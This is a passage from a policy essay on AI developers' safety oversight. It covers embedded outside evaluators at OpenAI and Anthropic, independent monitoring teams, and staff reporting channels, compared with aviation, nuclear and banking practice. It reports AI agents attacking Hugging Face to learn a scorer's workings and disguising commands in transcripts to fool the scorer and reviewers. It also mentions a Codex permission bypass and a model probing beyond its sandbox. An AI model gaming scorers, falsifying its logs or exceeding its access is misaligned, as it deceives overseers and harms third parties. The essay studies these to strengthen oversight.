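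Schuett acknowledged that internal audit adds cost and delay, and that there was little empirical evidence of its benefits. Banking offers some evidence on independent risk staff more generally. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli scored US banks on the strength and independence of their risk management. Banks that scored higher before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans and performed better during it. But cautious banks may have been more willing to appoint powerful risk officers, so the study can't show how much of the difference was due to the officers.

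The three lines model has also failed. In 2013 a British parliamentary commission on banking standards concluded that it had promoted a "wholly misplaced sense of security". Responsibilities had become blurred, and risk, compliance and audit staff lacked the status to challenge the people making money. An AI developer that copied the structure could get the same result if junior auditors had to challenge famous researchers.

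### NASA's independent technical authority

The Columbia inquiry found a similar weakness in NASA's safety staff. They attended the meetings about the foam strike but did not raise questions independently. The shuttle programme also funded them, so the managers whose work they reviewed controlled their resources.

The Board recommended an independent technical authority that would own the technical standards and have sole power to waive them. It would decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Under that arrangement, the managers working towards the Node 2 deadline could not have downgraded the foam loss of October 2002 themselves.

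NASA gave its chief engineer and safety staff more authority, but the head of the agency could still overrule them. At the review before the shuttle Discovery's July 2006 launch, the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against flying until NASA had fixed a remaining foam hazard. Michael Griffin, who ran the agency, overruled them. Scolese and O'Connor did not appeal, because the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle, and Discovery returned safely.

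A safe landing doesn't prove Griffin was right, just as earlier safe landings hadn't proved foam was harmless. But he heard the objection before the launch and had to take public responsibility for rejecting it, whereas Columbia's managers had never faced a formal objection from their safety staff. An AI developer could require similar accountability from a chief executive who restarts a run against the monitoring team's advice, by having the executive record the reasons and send them to the board the same day.

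### Boeing's own certifiers

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let some employees of aircraft makers approve designs on its behalf. They know the aircraft well, and the FAA could not afford enough engineers to replace them. Under the system Boeing used from 2009, the company selected these employees and they reported to its managers.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to react when the software activated by mistake in a simulator, and judged the result catastrophic. A US House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that several Boeing employees who acted for the Federal Aviation Administration knew of the test, but it found no evidence that anyone had told the agency.

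The committee also obtained an internal Boeing survey from 2016. Of the certifying employees who replied, 39% had felt undue pressure and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. The survey shows that having a formal duty to the regulator did not make these employees feel free to act on it, though it does not establish that pressure caused any particular mistake.

In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve each of these employees individually and prohibited companies from interfering with their work. Boeing changed whom they reported to. An expert panel appointed by the FAA found in 2024 that the new structure was better, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and decisions about whom to lay off first. Similarly, if an AI developer places safety specialists inside research teams and the research manager writes their annual reviews, a separate reporting line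 may give them little independence.

### Whether a separate team loses knowledge and influence

People who defend integrated safety teams can also cite the 737 MAX. A group of aviation regulators reviewed its certification in 2019 and found that the FAA had known too little about the software to assess it independently. The FAA was separate from Boeing and had the legal power to block the aircraft, but it understood too little about what it was approving to use that power well. An AI monitoring team that is separate from researchers could become just as uninformed, and faster, because models change more often than aircraft.

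Separation may also reduce the monitoring team's influence. Researchers tend to listen to colleagues who have helped them solve a problem, but may treat a distant reviewer as an obstacle and tell her as little as they can.

The US Navy has kept a separate safety authority without losing its expertise. The Navy created a safety programme called SUBSAFE after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard. A project manager controls the cost and schedule but may choose only among technical options that engineers outside the project have judged acceptable. A separate group checks that the work meets the standard. The Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963. It has since lost one, Scorpion, in 1968, which SUBSAFE had not certified.

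Better technology must explain part of that record. SUBSAFE also has an advantage over AI developers, because engineers can test a weld or a valve more reliably than anyone can test what a model will do. Even so, SUBSAFE shows that independent staff can stay knowledgeable if they control the technical standard and see the detailed evidence, rather than just a presentation at the end.

A developer could divide the work in a similar way. Safety specialists would sit with the researchers every day, attend their planning meetings and read the same logs. The head of the safety team would set the specialists' pay and assignments, and only the board could dismiss the head. If an alert stopped a run, the head would set the conditions for restarting it, such as a sealed network or a new test of the sandbox. The research manager could then choose the cheapest or quickest way to meet them. She could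 appeal to the chief executive against conditions she thought unreasonable, but the run would stay paused until he decided, and the board would see both sides of the argument.

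## Outside evaluators and auditors working inside the company

Even if only the board can dismiss the head of safety, she still works for the company, and the public has to rely on the company's account of what she found. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with working access inside a developer. The evaluator may have a desk, a company laptop and permission to question staff, and can check records that the company would never publish.

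Until recently, outside groups mostly tested a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught incidents like the Hugging Face break-in. Dangerous behaviour can begin while only employees are using a model, and the risk depends partly on the company's monitors and procedures, which are not covered by testing the model alone. A model may also recognise a test and behave better than usual. Apollo tests models for signs of deception and wants to work as an embedded evaluator, so it benefits from this argument. But the July case supports the argument, because the research model that did most of the damage was never on sale.

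### What an evaluator receives and gives up

An evaluator needs to see raw records and talk to the people who made them. A log can show that a responder let a test continue, but often only the responder can explain why. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots" (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026).

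In return, the evaluator accepts limits on what she may reveal. AI companies worry that she could take secrets to a rival, and anyone who holds sensitive records gives thieves another target. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

In the first exercises, little of what evaluators wrote became public straight away. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring systems to find weaknesses. METR (2026) said in March that Anthropic had received a 26-page report and that only some METR staff had seen a redacted version. METR published more detailed findings in May.

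OpenAI set tighter terms for a similar exercise between 21 July and 11 August. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Someone accompanied them on site, and the devices OpenAI lent them stayed on the premises. Besides the gap in monitoring, they found a possible way for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to bypass security limits and act with its user's full permissions.

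OpenAI received 61 pages, while the public got only a broad summary 72 days after the exercise ended. The researchers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed from the summary, so readers cannot tell whether the missing material would have changed its meaning. Both groups said they expected more openness in future evaluations.

### The inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in

While that exercise was under way, OpenAI let three other people investigate the models' behaviour in the break-in: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood. OpenAI planned one two-day visit, starting on the evening of 29 July, but invited them back on 5 and 6 August after they questioned how it had compiled the data. It invited them again on 15 and 16 August, when it gave them a fuller set of transcripts.

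The extra visits improved the findings. The investigators had thought "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the models' messages, meant a stage of a project. On the third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent, usually one that had assigned work to hundreds of others.

The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files to study, and about 1,300 transcripts with the models' unedited reasoning. At 10 minutes each, the transcripts alone would have taken each investigator about 72 hours even when divided among them, or 12 hours for every day on the premises. They therefore gave much of the reading to AI agents, and OpenAI provided unusually high usage limits for this work. This is a weakness because if the model that reads the logs shares a blind spot with the models that produced them, the investigators may miss the same behaviour that the company missed.

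The inquiry helps explain the model behavior recorded in OpenAI's chronology. METR found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents had already worked out how to generate the code that counted as a correct answer in the test, but they wrongly believed that the scoring software would also check how they had obtained it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that software worked.

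For monitoring teams, the most important finding is that in about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, an agent had disguised at least one action, so that the transcript showed a different command from the one the agent had run. All the examples were small. The agents were trying to fool the scorer, but a human reviewer would have read the same false entry. The investigators discovered this on their second-to-last day, so a two-day visit would probably have missed it.

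The investigators' private report had more than 100 direct quotations from the models' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public report to 30. The investigators paraphrased the others and marked the paraphrases. They also made some changes in response to OpenAI's comments on the report's structure, emphasis and tone. According to a statement at the top of the report, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it. Disclosing this is better than staying silent about redactions, but readers have to trust the investigators' judgement of what was important.

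A critic objected online that no other industry would call a report independent if its subject could edit it. OpenAI could also respond to unwelcome findings by refusing access next time or withdrawing free use of its models. METR partly conceded the point about access, writing that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies.

The report is still hard to dismiss as public relations, since it describes hundreds of OpenAI's agents knowingly joining an attack. The bigger problem is its scope, which left out how OpenAI's staff had handled the alerts. The investigators also did not see OpenAI's own report before publication or check its claims. OpenAI drew on their work when writing it, so where the two reports agree, OpenAI's adds little confirmation.

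### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that METR would work inside the company on much broader terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be accountable for its decisions but can't publish all the relevant information, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators can study that information and publish their reasoned conclusions.

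Anthropic has given six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic is encouraging its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

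Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, but METR may publicly challenge a redaction without revealing the removed text. This gives Anthropic a reason not to cut something merely because it is embarrassing, since METR could tell readers that it disagreed with the cut.

METR is the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers:

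| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, and the evaluator can dispute redactions publicly |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in the first tier and is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic may give it more access afterwards. Starting with limited access is reasonable for an untested partner, but it also lets the company see whether an evaluator is easy to work with before deciding how much to show it.

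These terms followed a dispute. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, though a person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open. The day before the announcement, METR had publicly asked developers to allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and to be open about access limits and redactions.

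An evaluator can check whether staff answer alerts properly without seeing model designs, but the ban on seeing them may still matter because monitoring depends on models writing down their reasoning. If a new design let a model do more of its thinking without writing anything, METR would need to know. Another person familiar with such talks told Reuters that information companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks.

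METR has since published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, on 20 October and 5 November. It had already been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports for a year, so these reviews alone are little evidence of what the new access adds. METR promises in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* that its report on the embedded work will describe its scope, access and limitations.

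### OpenAI's pilot

Sam Altman promised in September that evaluators at OpenAI would also get "employee-like access". On 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reproduces many of the terms.

| Organisation | What it will study | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months |
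| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run in the first phase |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |

Apollo will publish two reports, a clear improvement on the summary from the summer exercise. OpenAI may remove confidential evidence but may not ask for a cut simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo has the right to tell readers how the cuts affect its conclusions and which questions it could not assess. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right as essential.

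The rules about staff are much more restrictive. OpenAI approves a list of employees Apollo may talk to. If anyone else approaches Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An engineer who objects to restarting a run might well want to tell an outsider, but under this rule OpenAI would learn that she had tried.

Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, and evaluators should check what employees tell them anyway. But a responder's reasons for closing an alert may exist only in her memory, in which case Apollo can publish them only if OpenAI confirms them.

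None of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Von Arx. They could therefore miss a good deal about open alerts, since people often discuss strange behaviour informally before anyone formally reports it, as Anthropic's staff did in April.

thezvi welcomed the choice of partners but pointed out that none of them will check whether OpenAI keeps to its own safety practices and commitments. METR had asked to analyse internal incidents, and OpenAI acknowledged that the agreed scope was narrower than METR's proposal. Goodfire's independence is also open to question, since OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, though Goodfire is said to have turned the company down. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed called the programme a retreat from Altman's promise.

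OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said evaluators can ask to speak to employees not on the list. The pilot gives outsiders more than they had in July, but OpenAI has so far offered less than Altman promised and less than Anthropic gives METR.

### Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors

Anthropic compared its arrangement with bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) similarly bases inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant.

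| | METR at Anthropic | Examiners at large US banks | Inspectors at US nuclear plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them | Anthropic | The regulator | The regulator |
| Who pays them | METR, whose policy is to take no payment for such work | The regulator, often from fees that banks must pay | The regulator, largely from fees that plants must pay |
| Access | Like Anthropic's risk assessors, with exceptions | By law, all the bank's affairs | By law, the same as plant employees |
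| Number on site | Six | About 65 at JPMorgan in 2012 | Usually at least two |
| Length of stay | No limit announced | Lead examiners usually move after about five years | Usually seven years at most |
| Findings | Public, with redactions | Mostly confidential | Mostly public |
| Power over unsafe work | None announced | The regulator can order a bank to stop | The regulator can shut the plant |

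The greatest difference between METR and a nuclear plant's resident inspectors is legal power. Anthropic gives METR access by agreement, whereas federal rules require a nuclear plant to give its resident inspectors free office space and the same immediate access as regular employees. The rules also forbid plant staff to warn one another that an inspector is coming. Managers at a nuclear plant would break the law if they used a list of approved employees, like OpenAI's, to keep an inspector from seeing the work.

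METR's one advantage over bank examiners is that it can publish. Examiners can work confidentially because their agency can issue an order if a bank ignores them. METR has no agency with that power behind it, so limits on publication take away most of its influence.

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the banking comparison counts against Anthropic. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he wrote in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects a team that size to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents while also designing its own tests. This is a security vendor's opinion, but the METR inquiry had the same difficulty with a single incident.

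More people alone would not solve the problem. JPMorgan lost about $6.2 billion on derivatives trades in 2012 while some 65 examiners were working in the bank. A US Senate subcommittee found that JPMorgan's routine reports had shown breaches of its risk limits and that the examiners had not followed up on the breaches. Like an AI developer's reviewers, the examiners had received a warning without recognising its importance.

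Inspectors who work on site can still miss important problems. In March 1987 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania to shut down because operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room. The agency had inspectors based at the plant, but it learned of the problem from a tip. Employees are unlikely to give tips to an evaluator they cannot approach privately.

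### The risk of growing too close to the company

Evaluators who spend months working alongside a company's staff may come to share the staff's assumptions, or soften their findings to stay welcome. Economists call this capture when it happens to regulators. In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, reviewed bank supervision at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. One person told him they had seen capture set in within three weeks on the job.

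Legal power offers no protection if the agency is reluctant to use it. In late 2001, NRC staff suspected dangerous cracks at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio and drafted an order to shut it by the end of the year. The agency let the plant run until February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten a deep hole in the reactor's steel lid. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had delayed largely to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown.

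The most relevant study, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) by Esther Duflo and colleagues, describes an experiment with outside auditors who measured pollution at factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally each factory chose and paid its own auditor. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and the factories they audited went on to pollute less.

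The experiment changed several rules at once, so it cannot isolate the effect of the choice of auditor. Pollution readings are also much easier to recheck than a judgement about a model's intentions. Still, the experiment is a strong warning about letting a company choose its own assessor, as both Anthropic and OpenAI do. METR avoids the payment problem by relying on other funding, and raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, but it still depends on the companies for access.

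In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Sumit Agarwal and colleagues studied American banks that federal and state supervisors must take turns examining. Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did. The researchers attributed the gap partly to state supervisors' resources and their concern for the local economy, and found no evidence that hopes of a job in banking explained it. Rotation helped here because the second examiner's ratings revealed that the first had been lenient.

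AI evaluation is a small field, which makes it harder for evaluators to keep their distance from developers. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, which the OpenAI director Paul Christiano founded. A banking regulator would want a rule about such a connection, even though it isn't evidence of bias in METR's work. US law bars senior examiners who recently led a bank's supervision from working for that bank for a year after they leave the agency. Developers and evaluators could adopt the same rule by contract. They could also rotate the organisation that assesses a given subject every year or two, once enough organisations can do the work.

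### What laws and pledges require

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. They pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, and OpenAI cites its November pilot as support for that commitment, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A company could keep such a pledge with a narrow project, without giving an evaluator the access an employee has.

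Google and Meta had already accepted some outside scrutiny by taking part, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in the assessment described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The assessment examined the risk that AI agents used inside the companies would start operating outside the companies' control.

Illinois legislators have proposed firmer rules in SB 315, which provides for annual audits from 2028. Like internal audits, these would usually come long after the decision on whether to continue the work.

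AB 1405, a California bill introduced in 2025, proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way for people to report their misconduct. SB 813, introduced in California the same year, proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers. Certified developers would gain some protection in court, which would encourage developers to seek certification but also to look for the least demanding certifier, an option the Gujarat factories had with their auditors.

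Governments can already compel more from a developer than an outside evaluator can. In November California sued OpenAI, and its attorney general called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". In a lawsuit, a judge can order a company to hand over documents and its managers to testify. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model and restrict or withdraw it from the market, though these powers may not cover a research model that the developer never releases.

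### Whether an evaluator can stop the work

Anthropic and OpenAI give evaluators access and some right to publish, but neither company has announced that evaluators can stop a run. If METR's team at Anthropic saw an alert like the one at OpenAI on 27 June, it could question the responders and warn the company's risk staff, but Anthropic would decide whether to continue. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

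Published reports come out too late to affect how a company responds to a live alert. The report on the Hugging Face break-in appeared 44 days after the attack ended, which was quick for an inquiry of that size, so it could influence only how OpenAI handled the next incident.

An outside evaluator has no launch date to meet, which is a good reason to let her stop a training run. But she may know less about the run than the engineers do, and if she allows it to continue, she shares responsibility for the result and would later have to assess her own decision. A company that feared interruptions might also choose the evaluator least likely to cause any. Resident nuclear inspectors avoid some of these problems because they report to an agency that decides whether to close the plant, but no agency in the United States has a comparable role over AI training.

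A developer could instead let an evaluator require a response to her objections. If she objected in writing to continuing work during an unresolved alert, the company would have to pause the work for a fixed period, perhaps a few hours, while someone other than the run's manager replied. The objection and the reply would go to the board's safety committee the same day. The company could still overrule her, as NASA's head overruled his safety chief in 2006, but a named person would have to take responsibility for the decision.

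The evaluator could then publish how many objections she had made and how often the company had continued anyway. Those numbers would reveal no trade secrets. Anthropic has given up its veto over METR's findings about its practices, so METR may be able to publish these numbers without a new agreement.

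## Whether staff speak up inside the company

Outside evaluators can object only to decisions they hear about. The person with the best reason to doubt a decision is often a junior member of the monitoring team who has read the transcript. Her doubt can affect the decision only if she notices the problem, thinks it is worth mentioning, expects no punishment for raising it, knows whom to tell, and gets an answer from someone with the power to act.

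If each of those five things happened 80% of the time, only about 33% of doubts would get through. A perfect hotline would ensure that she knew whom to tell, but would raise the figure only to about 41%. The percentages are invented, but they help explain how a company can publish an excellent reporting policy and still hear little from its staff.

### Why good teams can look worse

Amy Edmondson, a management researcher at Harvard, expected well-run hospital teams to make fewer drug errors. For *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), she surveyed staff in eight units and compared their answers with the drug errors that investigators detected over six months. The units with better leadership had higher error rates, and the highest rate was about ten times the lowest.

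A second researcher, who did not know the error rates, interviewed staff and ranked the units by how openly people discussed mistakes. His ranking closely matched the error rates. Edmondson concluded that the better teams were probably more willing to reveal their mistakes. Eight units is a small sample, and nobody could count the errors that staff successfully hid, but the finding suggests that a low number of reported concerns may not mean a company has few problems.

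A much larger study, Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch's *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), suggests the same. It examined records from a company that runs reporting hotlines for other firms, and found that firms whose employees made more internal reports tended to face fewer lawsuits later. The study doesn't prove that the reports prevented any lawsuits, because well-managed firms may have both more internal reports and fewer lawsuits.

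*Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (Edmondson, 1999) uses the term "psychological safety" for a team's shared belief that its members can take risks with one another, such as admitting a mistake or questioning a colleague. Edmondson studied 51 teams at an office furniture manufacturer, using interviews, a survey of 427 members, and ratings from managers and others who relied on the teams' work. Teams with more psychological safety asked for more feedback and discussed errors more, and outsiders rated their performance higher.

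The survey measured everything at about the same time, so success may have made some teams feel safe. But the study suggests looking for silence team by team. Two monitoring teams at the same developer, with the same hotline and written policy, could differ greatly in how readily staff speak up if one lead welcomes questions and the other sighs at them.

In *Organizational Silence* (2000), a theoretical paper with no data of its own, Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken proposed an explanation for silence across a whole organisation. They argued that managers who dislike bad news, or who assume that they know best and that dissent is unhealthy, build organisations with few ways to disagree. Employees compare experiences and come to share a belief that speaking up is dangerous or pointless. Morrison and Milliken later interviewed 40 employees in various industries with Patricia Hewlin,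 and 85% recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise a concern with a boss.

Staff may stay silent because they fear the consequences of speaking up or because they think it is pointless, and the two reasons need different remedies. A ban on retaliation may reassure a reviewer who fears for her job, but it does nothing for one who raised three concerns last year and never heard back.

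### What a survey of safety culture can detect

Safety culture means the shared habits and expectations that shape how an organisation treats warnings and risk. Companies usually measure it with an anonymous questionnaire, which might ask whether managers would accept a delay for safety.

*Safety Climate and Injuries* (2010), a review by Jeremy Beus and colleagues, combined the results of earlier studies and found that workplaces whose staff rated safety higher in surveys tended to have fewer injuries afterwards. However, past injuries predicted the ratings better than the ratings predicted future injuries, so some of the link exists because people who have seen a colleague hurt rate their employer lower. Staff's views on whether managers were committed to safety predicted injuries more reliably than any other topic in the surveys.

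These studies could show a pattern because ordinary injuries are common enough to count. Disasters are too rare for that, and finding a problem in a survey doesn't fix it. In March 2010, the month before the Deepwater Horizon exploded, consultants surveyed its crew and judged the rig relatively strong in many core aspects of safety management. Yet 46% of the crew surveyed felt that some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations, according to the US national commission on the disaster.

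For an AI developer, a survey would be most useful for comparing teams and spotting changes after a new manager arrives or a colleague is dismissed. Members of a six-person monitoring team can guess who wrote what, so an outsider should collect the answers and combine those from small teams before managers see them. Even then, the people most afraid of their managers are the least likely to answer honestly.

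There is very little public evidence of this kind about AI developers. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports AI staff who raise concerns, claims to have evidence that many of them don't know, understand or trust their employers' reporting policies. AIWI campaigns for companies to publish those policies, so a developer's own survey results would be a useful check on the claim, but no developer is known to have published such results.

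### How nuclear plants handle concerns

In 1996 the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, said it expected plant owners to maintain a "safety conscious work environment." Workers should feel free to raise concerns, and managers should promptly review each one, prioritize it according to the danger, resolve it and tell the worker the outcome.

A worker at a US nuclear plant typically has several ways to report a safety concern. She can tell her supervisor or enter the problem in the plant's tracking system, which gives it a number and an owner. If she doesn't trust her managers, she can go to an employee concerns programme, whose staff work outside the management chain and can keep her name confidential. She can also go straight to the regulator, the NRC. In 2005 guidance, the NRC suggested that senior managers check proposed discipline for signs of retaliation.

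The NRC's description is a statement of policy, so a plant does not break the law merely by having a poor system. But retaliation is illegal, and the NRC can act when a system fails badly. In October 1996, after workers at the Millstone plant in Connecticut had complained of harassment for raising concerns, the NRC ordered the owner to write a new plan for handling such concerns and to pay for independent oversight of it. All three reactors were shut down at the time. The oversight lasted more than two years.

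Tracking a concern does not guarantee that anyone resolves it. At the Davis-Besse plant, staff formally recorded acid deposits on the reactor's lid in 1996, six years before workers found the hole in it. The operator restarted the plant after several refuelling shutdowns without fully removing the deposits. A record is useful only if someone must prove the problem is gone before the record can be closed.

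The NRC also has a procedure for its own staff that suits disagreements about judgement, because it doesn't require anyone to have broken a rule. An employee who disagrees with a document she is asked to approve can attach a written objection, and the managers responsible must answer it in writing. She can also submit a formal differing opinion to a panel that includes someone from a list she proposes, and she can appeal against the result.

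### The channels at AI developers

OpenAI and Anthropic have published policies for raising concerns. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), in its current form since January, separates misconduct from "AI Safety Concerns", which include unsafe model behaviour and weak safeguards. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* covers reports that the company may have broken that policy.

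| | OpenAI: misconduct | OpenAI: AI safety concerns | Anthropic: breaches of the scaling policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous reports | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Who looks into it | Usually compliance, employee relations or security staff | Compliance staff and subject experts, in a review that is not a formal investigation | Staff can choose who receives the report, and the company must investigate |
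| Deadlines | Aims to acknowledge within 2 business days and update within 30 days | None | "Promptly" |
| Route to the board | Company may notify the audit committee | Compliance may pass it to the safety committee | Quarterly updates on all reports, and prompt notice of a confirmed, material safety risk |
| Employee's right to appeal to the board | None stated | None stated | None stated, but a director can receive reports about the Responsible Scaling Officer |
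| Retaliation | Banned | Banned | Company promises protection |

Anthropic's rules give directors more information, because the quarterly updates include reports that the company could not confirm. Staff can also avoid the Responsible Scaling Officer by reporting to an executive who doesn't work for him. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) notes that in the original version, reports about the officer went to Anthropic's president. They now go to a director as well, which is a clear improvement. Staff can now also ask informally whether something might be a breach (Anthropic, 2026), which should help those who are unsure.

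Both companies treat broken rules more seriously than bad judgement. At OpenAI, the compliance team can close a concern if reviewers find that the right people made the safety decision with enough information, even if the employee still thinks the decision was dangerous. Anthropic's anonymous channel is for possible breaches of its safety commitments. The company directs suggestions for improving safety to a general forum, according to its *Voluntary Commitments*. Neither company has published anything like the NRC's procedure for formal disagreements.

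The difference has a good reason: safety staff at a developer constantly disagree about questions that nobody can settle yet, and formally investigating every disagreement would exhaust everyone. But whether to let a run continue during an open alert is usually a matter of judgement, so the weaker process covers the decisions that most need a second opinion.

Google DeepMind and xAI described their own whistleblowing policies in a late-2025 questionnaire, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025). Both said that staff could report anonymously and that investigations could start without managers' approval, even when they involved senior managers. xAI also said that its policy did not explicitly ban any of the listed forms of retaliation, which included dismissal and demotion.

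### What the ratings measure

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored 12 developers' safety frameworks, including on what they promised staff who speak up. On that measure, Anthropic and G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 90%, and Microsoft and xAI scored 75%. OpenAI scored 25% because its framework mentioned a whistleblower policy but did not promise freedom from retaliation. Most of the others scored 10% or less.

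OpenAI's low score reflects an omission from one document. The company already had a separate policy, published in 2024, that banned retaliation and allowed anonymous reports. xAI's framework promised to protect whistleblowers, but its questionnaire answers described a policy with almost no detail on retaliation. Stelling and colleagues warn that written commitments may not reflect what companies do.

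AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) judged that the January revision at least partly met eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations and called it the most comprehensive policy from any leading AI developer. But it found no way to appeal and no clear evidence that the compliance team is independent of executives. The policy also did not commit to the monthly updates that California law requires for some reports.

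Ratings that consider a company's conduct can differ from those based only on its written policies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) considered Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper but "undermined" by Meta's enforcement of an agreement not to criticise the company. For governance and accountability, the index gave Anthropic a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. These grades also cover company structure, so they are only a rough guide to how safe it is for staff to speak up.

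Employees probably judge whether it is safe to speak up more by what happens to their colleagues than by any policy. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 said the dismissals were having a chilling effect, while the company denied firing anyone for raising concerns. Even if the denial is true, staff who don't believe it may keep quiet.

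AIWI also cites research in which people who reported internally accounted for more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under US federal whistleblower laws. But most people who report a problem tell their employer first, so internal reporters would make up most of the cases even if internal reporting were no riskier than going outside. To compare the risks, researchers would need to know how many people reported each way without facing retaliation.

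### A junior reviewer disagrees

Suppose a developer has adopted OpenAI's reporting policy and its 30-minute rule. On a Saturday afternoon, a junior reviewer reads a transcript in which a model in training tried three times to reach a server outside its sandbox. The shift lead decides a badly configured test caused the attempts, closes the alert after 20 minutes, and lets the run continue. The reviewer remembers a similar alert from a different run two weeks earlier.

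She made the connection only because she happened to be working on both days and the company kept no shared record of alerts.

Her concern could stall next because the lead has closed hundreds of alerts and she has closed 12, so she may assume he has already thought of it. He could make it easier for her to speak up by asking every reviewer for the best reason to doubt his explanation before he closes a serious alert. She would then be answering his question instead of starting an argument.

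The lead also writes her performance review. OpenAI's definition of retaliation includes subtle acts, such as isolating someone, but excludes "honest feedback or performance management". If she gets a poor review in December for being slow to close alerts, it may be impossible to tell whether it is retaliation or honest feedback. A manager outside the team should therefore read the reviews of anyone who has recently objected to a decision, much as the NRC suggests for discipline. OpenAI's policy provides for a follow-up 30 to 45 days after some misconduct cases close, but not after safety concerns.

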